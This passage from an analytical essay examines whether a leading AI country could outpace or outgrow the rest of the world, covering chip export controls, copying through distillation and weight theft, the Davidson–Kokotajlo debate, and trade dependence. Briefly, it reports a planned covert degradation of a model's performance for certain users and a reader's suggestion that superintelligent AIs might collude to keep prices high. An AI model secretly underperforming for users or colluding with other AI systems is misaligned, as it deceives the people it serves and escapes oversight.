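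The true lead is longer than the gap between public releases if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after an American one with the same score. If the American company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company held its own back for one, the true lead was seven months. If both companies held their models back for three months, the true lead was five months, the same as the public gap.

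If a leader kept its best models for its own research during a takeoff, public scores would reflect its capabilities least accurately when it was progressing fastest.

### Chips and export controls

A follower that learns the leader's methods still needs chips to use them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With the same software, the United States could run roughly seven times as many automated researchers as China.

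We can convert this into a lead in time too. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If China's total capacity also doubled every nine months, it would need a little over two years to reach the current American level. China is therefore much closer in models than in chips, which suggests that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently or get a lot of help from copying. Extra chips may also have improved the American models less than we might expect.

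The gap is smaller between China and a single American company. If five American companies divided the American share equally, each would have about 14% of the world total, not much more than all of China has. China's chips are also spread across several companies, but its government could pool them.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times, and in 2025 it let the chip designer Nvidia sell China some chips less powerful than its best. Smuggling weakens the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. By comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly twice that much on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Stewart also cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United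 States to disruptions in the chip supply, so tighter controls could still hurt it.

In 2026 the American government also intervened over access to models. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that, after a dispute about a way around the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users while it negotiated with the government. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to export controls. Fable later returned with stricter filters. The episode shows that a government can quickly cut off foreign access to a leading model, at least if it is willing to have domestic users lose access too.

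### How followers copy

The easiest way to copy is to read what the leader publishes. Just knowing that a method works saves a follower from trying several that don't. Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to think, which Davidson believes made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Followers can learn even more from an open-weight release, and American companies can study Chinese models in the same way.

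Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, offering some of them enormous sums. Meta's best model was about 12 points below the record in April 2025 and about 7 points below it in August 2026. Hiring may have helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips, and it still hadn't caught up.

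A follower can also collect a better model's answers to many questions and train its own model to produce similar ones, a technique developers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A follower can distill only what the leader lets customers see, and can't start until the leader's model is available. The first limit might help explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than you would expect from its general score, since American companies try to stop their models from answering dangerous requests. But that is a guess, and Moonshot may just have put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

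Leaders are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic planned to secretly reduce Fable 5's performance for people who used it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan after criticism. The model still has a safeguard against distillation, and Osmani, a software engineer, notes that Anthropic won't publish how it works because that could help people get around it. Blocking every suspicious customer would also block some honest ones.

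Hardware takes longer to copy, because a rival that buys a chip or a robot and takes it apart still lacks the factory, suppliers and experience needed to make one. The hardest hardware to copy is probably the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype could produce the right kind of light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

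Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the leader's capability all at once. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated state attacks aimed specifically at the company. Insiders are a danger too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers.

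A stolen model would soon be out of date if the thief used it without improving it. But the thief could use it for AI research, starting level with the leader in software. The leader's advantage would then depend mainly on having more chips and skilled staff, and on any discoveries that weren't in the stolen files.

### Does copying speed up as much as invention?

These channels have kept followers within months of the leader while people still do much of the research. In 2025, Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about whether followers would stay that close if AI made research a hundred times faster. They were discussing Davidson's Forethought article, which treats copying as the main reason one country might fail to outgrow the others.

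Kokotajlo thought copying would make little difference, because he expected it to stay at roughly human speed even if the leader's AI invented things 100 times faster. By the time foreign engineers had worked out how to make a product, it would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks. Once AI did the research, no person would need to know the important secrets, so a rival would have nobody to bribe or hire. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack.

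Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention. A copier has to solve much the same problem as the inventor but starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. If AI can design something from nothing 100 times faster, it should also be able to design it from clues 100 times faster. Davidson agreed that there would be less spying and hacking, but thought these accounted for only a small part of copying.

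Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo pictured a superintelligent leader competing with ordinary human engineers, while Davidson assumed that other countries would also have strong AI, either their own or someone else's. Kokotajlo then agreed that if the followers had similarly good AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. So the main question is how good the follower's AI is when the leader's becomes very fast.

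Suppose that inventing a new product takes 100 months of work at human speed, and copying one takes a fifth as much work. If the leader's AI works 100 times as fast as humans, the leader invents one product a month.

| Follower's speed (human speed = 1) | Time to copy one product | Products the leader invents meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 20 |
| 10 | 2 months | 2 |
| 20 | 1 month | 1 |
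| 100 | 6 days | 0.2 |

At human speed, the follower finishes its copy when the product is 20 generations old. At 20 times human speed, it can copy products as quickly as the leader invents them. More generally, a follower can keep pace by copying alone if

follower's speed / leader's speed ≥ work to copy / work to invent.

A slower follower could stop falling further behind by skipping some products and copying only the newest. This works less well if making the newest product requires tools that the follower also skipped.

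The condition may well hold today. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before implies a modest advantage in speed. Even a follower with no help from AI could keep up by copying methods that take less than half as much work to copy as to invent.

### What would a six-month gap mean?

Kokotajlo estimated the follower's speed from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that he co-wrote. In that scenario, when the leading project is improving its algorithms 100 times as fast as people could, a project six months behind isn't yet as good at research as the best people. Kokotajlo judged by eye that the leader continues to do research about 100 times as fast as the follower later on. On the condition above, a follower that far behind could keep up only if copying took less than 1% of the work of inventing. He admitted that research speed is only a rough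 guide to how fast an AI can reverse-engineer a product.

Davidson separately estimated that if software improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month gap would be worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. A follower without the leader's better methods would need about a million times as much computing power to match the leader. A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings, so effective compute would be doubling about every nine days.

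Davidson suggested that this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. They would also be smarter, perhaps by twice the gap between a top expert and a median one. He therefore accepted that a country like Germany, using Chinese AI that was six months behind, might well be too slow to copy American technology.

These figures come from a scenario that Kokotajlo himself called an extremely unconfident best guess. A six-month lead would matter much less if software improved more slowly. With one doubling every four months, the leader would be only 2.8 times ahead, and a follower could probably still copy most things.

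Davidson had two other reasons to think followers might keep up. The first is that rapid software progress must eventually run out, after which followers would get equally good AI and might still have years to copy physical technology. Kokotajlo expected factories and robots to multiply too quickly for that. He also thought a leader that saw its rivals about to catch up would try to slow them down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that a state trying to win such a race has two main priorities, slowing its competitors and not slowing itself. Davidson thought a leader that could hold rivals back for years would have a massive advantage.

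The second is that followers might be able to use the leaders' AI instead of relying on their own. If two American projects were about equally advanced, competition could push both to sell their best models abroad, and German companies could use those models to copy American products. A single project with no close rival could refuse to sell its best models, or forbid customers to use them for copying.

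Today's gaps give both Davidson and Kokotajlo some support. The top American laboratories appear to be weeks apart, which is the kind of competition Davidson had in mind. The best Chinese models are about five months behind, close to the six-month gap that worried Kokotajlo. But Chinese developers have stayed that close while American companies sold them access to their models or published useful results. If those companies kept their best models in-house during a takeoff, the gap would probably grow.

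## Could the largest economy outgrow the rest of the world?

In a 2025 article for Forethought, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate by growing until every other economy was tiny by comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would go to war to stop it.

The argument depends on why growth sped up in the past. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains that over the last 10,000 years, rising output led to more people, capital and technology, all of which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer societies began having fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra workers. Full automation would restore the loop, so Davidson expects it to make growth speed up as the economy gets larger, as in the hyperbolic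 equation.

Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the smaller economy needs 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If the two are isolated from each other and follow the same accelerating path, the lead stays at 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller and produces more than 99% of their combined output. A lead this large therefore doesn't require output to double in weeks. A doubling time of two years is within the range that Binder's data support for automated industry.

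### From countries to trading blocs

In practice countries trade, so we have to compare trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc three times its size, and that bloc would grow faster.

The table shows what happens when the world splits into two sides that exchange neither goods nor technology. Both sides get the same AI at the same time, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its size.

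| Country's share at the split | Its share when the larger side has grown tenfold | Its share when the larger side has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 58% | 84% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 70% | 93% | 99% |

The country in the top row doesn't get poorer. Its output rises by about half while the rest of the world's rises a hundredfold.

The larger of the two sides always grows faster, so a country can outgrow a bloc of all other countries only if it produces more than half of world output when the two sides separate.

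Half of world output is enough for a country to outgrow the rest of the world however the other countries organise themselves, but a smaller share could be enough if they were divided. If the world split into three separate blocs with 40%, 35% and 25% of output, the largest would have 92% by the time its economy had grown a hundredfold.

The threshold also depends on both sides being equally good at turning output into growth. If better AI let the leader grow twice as fast as a rival of the same size, it would need only just over a third of world output (2s > 1 − s, where s is its share). This lower threshold is relevant because the country trying to outgrow everyone else would probably have the best AI.

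Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain its way to half. Its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading, so it couldn't credibly threaten to do so. The natural bargain would divide the gains so that everyone's share stayed the same, and the United States hasn't reached a majority of world output after a century of trade. A country that already had more than half could bargain much harder, since it would outgrow the rest of the world even without a deal.

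Shares of world output can still change when countries trade, though, and access to the leader's goods doesn't always keep a country from falling further behind. According to Coefficient Giving, output per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

### Could any country reach half?

World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The United States produced about 26% of it and China about 17%. China's share is larger at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. On that measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% and the United States 14.6%.

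Under conventional forecasts of AI's effects, neither country would reach half of world GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. The highest estimate for the United States that doesn't assume full automation is 45% after ten years. Even if the rest of the world gained nothing from AI, a gain of that size would raise the American share only from 26% to 34%.

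Davidson therefore turns to the Industrial Revolution. As the section on history described, an eightfold rise like Britain's would take the United States to about 70% of world output. But Davidson measures Britain's rise from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before industrialisation. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share was about 1% in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. The ratio of British output to everyone else's rose only 3.3-fold between 1700 and 1870. The choice of starting date makes a big difference to the result:

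| | Share in 2025 | If its ratio to the rest rises eightfold | If it rises 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market exchange rates | 26% | 74% | 54% |
| United States, purchasing power parity | 15% | 58% | 36% |
| China, market exchange rates | 17% | 61% | 40% |
| China, purchasing power parity | 20% | 66% | 45% |

The eightfold rise would take either country past half of world output on either measure, but the smaller rise would do so only for the United States, and only at market exchange rates. Neither measure is quite right for this purpose, because GDP includes services such as haircuts, while the output that matters most is whatever helps an economy grow further, such as chips, robots and power stations.

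Britain never came close to producing half of world output. Even with its empire, it produced about 24% in 1870, and half of that came from India.

At market exchange rates, the rest of the world produces 2.8 times as much as the United States, so the United States would have to gain about one and a half doublings on everyone else to match their combined output. That takes a head start of 18 months if automated production doubles every year, or three years if it doubles every two years. The best Chinese AI models are about five months behind the best American ones, but China might take much longer to get enough chips to run an automated economy. America's allies might have no delay if they could rent American AI from the start.

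China might do better if it led in AI. Davidson thinks its share of world output could rise to about two-thirds, especially if developing superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. China already accounts for 11.7% of world exports, compared with 9.9% for the United States. Its main weakness is chips, since it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

An alliance may already produce more than half of world output, without AI raising its share. Davidson adds up the approximate shares of the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), the United Kingdom (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), which come to 50.5%. If Australia left, the total would fall to 49%. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little over two points. At purchasing power parity, the alliance falls well short of half, because all 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced together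 produce only 39.4% of world output.

### Why the leader might not try

A country that wants the largest possible share of world output may have to accept less output. In an invented example, free trade would bring American output to 300 and everyone else's to 200, while a ban on technology exports would bring them to 240 and 60. The ban would raise the American share from 60% to 80% but make Americans a fifth poorer. Davidson notes that Americans might end up richer if growth eventually stopped and they held a larger share of the final total. They might also end up poorer, if continued trade would have made that total much bigger.

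Exporters would not choose to stop selling abroad. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both gain from the deal. German engineers may also learn how to build robots by taking it apart, but the American firm has little reason to care if that reduces its country's future share of world output. To protect that share, the government would have to forbid such sales or make foreigners pay for what they learned. If it restricted American AI companies' exports, they would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

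The American government currently wants to sell AI technology to other countries. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports", and the European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. That policy could make the United States very rich and influential, but it would also spread the technology that other countries need to keep up.

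However, access to the best models has become less open. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model only to organisations in the United States. When the company wanted to expand access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model available. The delays were short and the reported aim was mostly to prepare for cyberattacks, but they show that a government can favour domestic users without planning to dominate the world economy.

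Other countries might even cut themselves off, which in the arithmetic above would mean leaving the larger bloc voluntarily. Leicht worries that middle powers will respond to their dependence on American AI by protecting domestic alternatives. Their firms would then have worse AI and need protection from foreign competitors, so the barriers would spread to more of the economy. Such countries could still get richer by today's standards while becoming irrelevant to the world economy.

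### Who gets the output from factories abroad?

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead. AI that can design a better robot still needs factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, and most of these are in other countries. An American AI might tell German workers how to use their existing machines to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

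AI's users are already distributed very differently from its computers. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 but only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. Web traffic is a crude guide to where AI does valuable work, but the low US share fits Davidson's expectation that much of the benefit will arise abroad.

Who profits from the German robots depends on how many companies can supply the AI. A monopolist could charge enough to take most of the gains. If several American companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. One reader doubted that this competition would last, because superintelligent AIs might be smart enough to coordinate and keep prices high.

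Kokotajlo thought it mattered little where the factories were. European colonisers built mines, factories and railways in Africa, America and India, but the local people didn't end up in charge. Davidson found the comparison chilling but pointed out that anything made in Germany, for example, counts towards German GDP, and the German government can tax it. Kokotajlo agreed that taxes would give other countries a substantial share of the money, if the country with superintelligence let them collect it.

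GDP is an imperfect measure of dominance because it counts output by where it is produced, regardless of who owns the factories. If an American company owned every factory in Germany, their output would still count toward German GDP. If American owners could take their profits home or decide what their foreign factories built next, the United States might control more than half of the world's productive capacity while producing well under half of its GDP. But the German government could tax the factories heavily or seize them, which it couldn't do to factories in Texas. A country that plans to cut others off would therefore gain less from owning factories abroad than from having them at home.

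### Who would organise the effort?

Even if the American government could stop its companies from exporting, many Americans wouldn't want it to. Davidson thinks that shutting out other democracies, and making everyone poorer, would go against widely held beliefs about freedom and justice. He describes two situations in which a country might try anyway.

A small group might seize power and want to outgrow the world for its own sake. If obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy, the group wouldn't need to persuade officials or companies to give up profitable exports.

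The alternative is an alliance of democracies that excludes only authoritarian countries, for reasons of ideology or national security. Davidson considers this the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow the rest, because the allies could extend existing controls on AI chips. Such an alliance would be easier to defend to voters, and its members could keep trading with each other. Davidson adds that a Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI.

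### Would the winners split up again?

If an alliance outgrew everyone else, some of its members could then do the same to the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. If this continues, the group shrinks to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51. If every split were random, a founding member would have only about a 4% chance of being one of the last two. Davidson gives four reasons why the bloc might form anyway:

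1. Its members might accept the risk, just as people stage coups even though this makes a later coup against them more likely.
2. A shared ideology might hold them together, and no smaller group within the bloc might have a comparable cause to unite it.
3. They might use AI to make binding commitments never to split.
4. The bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop 51% of its economy from breaking away.

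Davidson finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing. The government reason is strong for a country, though a reader asked where a government would get its power if a small elite owned almost everything and everyone else was poor. That reason doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no government above its members, and an alliance is the only kind of bloc that might already produce half of world output.

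America's allies would have particular reason to worry, because on Davidson's figures the United States produces almost exactly half of the alliance's output. Once the alliance had outgrown the rest of the world, even a small further gain would let the United States outgrow its allies too. They could ask for guarantees beforehand, such as part-ownership of the AI systems, but these would give little protection if the allies couldn't enforce them later. A shared belief in democracy might be enough to reassure them, though they would be relying on it to last through a period of extraordinary change.

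### How much depends on keeping technology at home

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, and is "pretty unsure" whether copying would keep the United States or its bloc below 90% of world output. He is less worried about the need for some foreign suppliers, because he thinks a country might accept a temporary loss of output to replace them.

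Copying is an even more basic problem for the argument than this suggests. Suppose a fully automated economy has K machines, including the robots and computers that do the work, and each machine produces T units of output a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, and we ignore wear and tear, then

dK/dt = sTK,

so the stock of machines grows at the rate sT, whatever the size of K. With fixed technology, as in Binder's automated economy, a larger country therefore grows no faster than a smaller one.

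For growth to speed up, technology (T) has to improve. A larger economy can do more research, so if each country uses only its own discoveries, T rises faster in the larger one and it pulls ahead. If every country uses the same discoveries, T is the same everywhere, and faster growth doesn't widen the gap between countries that reinvest the same fraction of their output.

The more-than-half condition is therefore mathematically sound, but it applies only where a country's growth speeds up with its own size, which in this simple model requires its improvements to stay at home. Some would stay there even without secrecy. For example, a factory gets better at making something by making a lot of it, and a rival can't learn all of that from the finished product. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement in an automated economy would be of this kind. If very little of it would be, a country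 that started with 60% of world output and sold its technology freely would still have about 60% after the world economy had grown a thousandfold.

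## Would full automation free the leading economy from trade?

A leader that wants to keep its improvements at home has to stop selling some of its products abroad, which would give other countries less reason to sell it what it needs. Davidson raises this objection himself in his article for Forethought, because no country today makes everything its growth requires. Whether automation would change that depends on why countries trade.

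### Which reasons for trade would machine labour remove?

Countries often import things they could make more efficiently themselves. Suppose an American worker can make ten chips or ten shirts a day, and a Bangladeshi worker can make one chip or five shirts. The American is better at both, but gives up one chip for every shirt, while the Bangladeshi gives up only a fifth of a chip. Both countries gain if Americans make chips and trade them for Bangladeshi shirts at a rate between those two. This is comparative advantage, and much of it comes from differences in skills. If both countries ran the same AI on the same robots, those differences would disappear.

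If only the leader has AGI, comparative advantage still applies, but the leader gains little from it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers trade between human workers and a vast "country" of AI systems. He points out that a large enough country makes both goods instead of specialising, so its own costs set the price. For example, if a leader with billions of machine workers makes shirts at a cost of one chip each, Bangladeshis can also sell theirs for one chip. The Bangladeshis get all the gains from the trade, and the leader would lose almost nothing by ending it.

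Another reason to trade is that some products are cheap only in large volumes, or must sell worldwide to repay their development costs. Automation doesn't change this, but growth would give the leader a bigger market at home. The American economy produces 26% of world output, so two doublings would make it about as large as the whole world's is now. It could then support almost any industry that needs a world market today. Trade would still help if the most efficient scale of production had grown too.

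Countries also buy from foreign firms that know how to do something nobody else can. Training engineers takes years today, but once an AI has learned a skill, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The AI has to learn the skill first, however, and much of what it needs to know may be unwritten and known only to people who work for someone else.

Trade in raw materials would probably outlast trade that depends on skill, because copying an AI can supply skills that a country lacks but can't create lithium deposits.

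### How much do countries lose without trade?

Economists have estimated what various countries would lose if they stopped trading altogether. In the simplest standard model, the fraction of its real income that a country keeps is

λ^(1/ε)

where λ is the share of its spending that goes on domestic goods, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between imports and domestic goods. If 90% of spending is domestic and ε is 5, the country loses about 2% of its income. If ε is 1, it loses 10%.

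More detailed models give larger losses. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, used data from 2008 on 30 industries in each country. The first two columns of this table reproduce estimates that Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare published in 2014, and the last is Baqaee and Farhi's own preferred estimate:

| | Ignoring trade in parts and materials | Including it | Including it, with inputs hard to replace |
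|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Japan | 2.4% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| France | 9.8% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Mexico | 11.5% | 16.2% | 44.5% |

The loss for the United States roughly doubles when the model includes parts and materials, because firms import many goods that consumers never see. It rises again in the last column because Baqaee and Farhi assume that firms can't easily replace one kind of input with another. In the earlier models, a firm whose steel becomes more expensive buys less of it and more of something else, so steel's share of its costs never changes. In Baqaee and Farhi's model, firms have to spend a larger share of their money on an essential input when it becomes scarce.

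Even an input that makes up a small share of costs can matter a lot if firms can't easily replace it. Suppose every product needs an input that makes up 1% of costs, and leaving trade makes that input 100 times as expensive. In the flexible model, output falls by 4.5%. With the limited substitution between different kinds of input that Baqaee and Farhi assume, it falls by about a third. If firms can't replace the input at all, output halves.

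Even the highest American estimate may understate the loss to a country that can no longer get something irreplaceable. The data divide the economy into only 30 industries, so they group the most specialised chipmaking equipment with goods that many countries can make. The estimates also compare an economy before it leaves trade with that economy after it has adjusted, so they leave out the years it might take to build the missing factories.

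More basically, these figures describe economies run by people. An automated economy might adjust faster, because a robot can switch jobs as soon as someone loads the right software. But it would use far more machinery and computing than today's economy, so it might depend more on the products that are hardest to replace.

### Advanced chips

Chips are the hardest case today because single companies control whole stages of production. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A country that acquired ASML's blueprints would still need most of those suppliers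 or replacements for them.

China's attempt to build its own lithography machines gives some idea of how long this work takes people. Low and colleagues argue that forecasts should start from the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines. For immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and easier technology, they suggest the mid-2030s.

The second forecast date may already be too late. In July 2026, about a month after that forecast, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that China had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines and planned to deliver them to major chipmakers that year. First deliveries are far from matching ASML's volume and reliability, and China still provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of the year. Analysts quoted in *China's DUV progress not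 the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) didn't think ASML's dominance was at risk. China also publicised progress on EUV in October, though *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a large remaining gap.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much trouble a company like ASML could cause for a leader with superintelligence. Davidson expected that replacing ASML would take many months, because it keeps important data on offline machines, some of its knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and its factories took many years' worth of its suppliers' output to build. If the leader refused to share the profits, ASML could wait six months and help the runner-up catch up instead. ASML might therefore get a large share of the gains from better chips, and these payments would make it harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else.

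Kokotajlo thought the leader would get around this. It could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff, or offer its suppliers enough money to sell to the leader instead. He thought the leader could then build its own machines in less than six months. He added that ASML is about the best example of a company with this kind of power. There are many robot makers and mining companies, so they would find it much harder to hold out together.

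If the forecast is right that China needs at least 11 more years, the leader would have to work more than 20 times as fast to finish in six months, including making and testing physical parts. Even if AI could make nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would take over a year at China's pace. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kokotajlo, because his leader could buy from ASML's suppliers, which export controls make difficult for China. But those suppliers have limited capacity, and governments could forbid them to sell or block a takeover of ASML.

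ASML's bargaining power depends on whether the runner-up becomes a competing buyer before the leader can replace ASML's machines. If a replacement takes 18 months and the runner-up is six months behind, ASML can wait for the second buyer. If the leader delays its rivals by three years, it will have its own machines before another buyer appears, so ASML can't wait. Davidson thought the possibility of such a delay was the strongest part of Kokotajlo's case.

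A leader that lost access to new lithography machines would still have the chips it already owned, so it would lose little output at first. But it would lose the ability to expand its computing power, and that loss would matter more the faster it hoped to grow.

It also matters who stops trading. An alliance of the United States and the European Union would include ASML, and Taiwan might join too. Unlike the United States alone, such an alliance could stop trading with everyone else and still keep most of the chip industry.

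### How long would recovery take?

Davidson supposes for illustration that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. That is worse than any of the estimates in the table above, but it may be reasonable for an economy that can't get new chips. To return to its old level, output has to triple, which takes log₂(3), or about 1.6 doublings. This table gives the recovery time for various losses, assuming that growth continues at its usual pace after the fall:

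| Output lost | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (United States) | 0.2 | 10 months | 2.4 months | 6 days |
| 44.5% (Mexico) | 0.85 | 3.4 years | 10 months | 26 days |
| Two-thirds | 1.6 | 6.3 years | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| Nine-tenths | 3.3 | 13 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

If output doubled every month, a country could lose two-thirds of it and recover in under two months, which helps explain why Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss.

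But growth might slow, because an automated economy uses its output to build more machines. If the same machines produce only a third as much because they lack parts, and the country reinvests the same share of output, its growth rate also falls to a third. The doubling time then rises from one year to three, and recovery takes almost five years instead of 19 months. Recovery would be faster if the country found substitutes for the missing parts in the meantime. So the table's times are reasonable only for a country that can replace its imports quickly. A country that still needed foreign lithography machines probably couldn't keep doubling its computing power every month without them.

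The leader's share of world output might also fall, because the other countries could go on trading with each other and so might lose less. If every country lost two-thirds of its output, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. But if the others lost only a third while the leader lost two-thirds, the leader's share would fall to 43%. It would then be smaller than the other countries combined, and if growth speeds up with size, it would fall further behind them.

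### Leaving slowly, or threatening to

Davidson thinks a country would more likely separate gradually, building its own suppliers while still buying from foreign ones. Its output would then never fall, though it would grow more slowly for a while.

Suppose an economy that doubles every year spends a third of its investment on replacing foreign suppliers. Its doubling time rises to 18 months, so after three years it is four times its original size instead of eight. If it instead stopped trading suddenly and lost two-thirds of its output, it would be only 2.7 times its original size after three years, even if its growth rate never slowed. Gradual separation leaves the leader larger in this example, but it gives other countries three more years to copy the leader's technology and build substitutes for its products. They may also notice what the leader is doing and stop selling to it before it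 is ready.

A country that could manage alone might do better without ever leaving. Suppose the leader and the rest of the world together produce 300 if they trade. If they don't, the leader produces 120 and the others 60. Trade therefore adds 120, and if they split that equally, the leader ends up with 180 and the others with 120. Now suppose the leader builds its own suppliers, so that it could produce 160 alone. Trade adds only 80, and an equal split gives the leader 200 and the others 100. The leader's share has risen from 60% to 67%, although trade continues as before and total output is the same. (This ignores the cost of building the suppliers.)

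Davidson thinks a country with more than half of world output could insist on trade terms that still let it outgrow everyone else. But those terms would have to stop foreigners from learning from its products, no matter how much they paid for them.

Dependence can grow in the other direction too. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country that replaces local workers with AI agents run by foreign companies. Leaving out taxes, the price of an agent's work is

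ζ × (cost of local work) + (1 − ζ) × (supplier's cost)

where ζ is the supplier's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If local accountants cost 100, the agent costs its supplier 10, and ζ is 0.5, the price is 55. A few years later, the accountants have retired and nobody has trained new ones, so going back to local work would cost 200. When the contract comes up for renewal, the price rises to 105, which is more than the accountants used to cost. A leader that sells AI services could therefore gain bargaining power over its customers simply because they have forgotten how to do without it.

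### Raw materials and energy

Binder thinks the world has enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's. In his calculation, mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. The earlier example of an essential input that makes up 1% of costs partly supports him. If that input becomes ten times as expensive, output falls by at most 8%, even if nothing can replace it. If it becomes 100 times as expensive, output could halve.

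Oil is the exception. Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though burning them at that scale would do a lot of damage to the climate. An economy could switch to solar, batteries and nuclear power instead, but it would grow more slowly.

These estimates are for the whole world. A leader might lack a material that is plentiful elsewhere, and the relevant cost is then that of finding a substitute, recycling, or mining poorer deposits at home. Cheap robots and energy would make all three easier. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, once they no longer need workers to run it. If so, a fully automated economy might be able to do without imported minerals, at least if it had time to prepare.

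### The danger of a blockade during the transition

A leader that developed AGI wouldn't immediately have the self-sufficient automated economy Binder describes. It would have a lot of very good AI but very few robots, and Binder expects the machine tools needed to build more robots to be scarce too. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. More people might even go to work in factories for a while.

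During these years the leader would have good reason to buy machines and materials from anyone who would sell them. Most of the world's factories are abroad, so an American leader would depend heavily on foreign industry even if its AI were far ahead. It would also be growing slowly by the standards of a takeoff. If the first doubling takes about four years, losing two-thirds of its output would set it back more than six years, and a lead of a few months in AI might disappear long before it recovered.

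Rivals could exploit this by refusing to sell to the leader or blockading its ports. The leader could prepare by stockpiling, but a fast-growing economy uses up its stocks quickly. If its use of some imported material doubles every year, a stockpile equal to one year's use at the current rate lasts nine months, and a five-year stockpile lasts only 26 months. The leader could stretch its supplies by growing more slowly, but then it would lose some of the advantage it was trying to protect.

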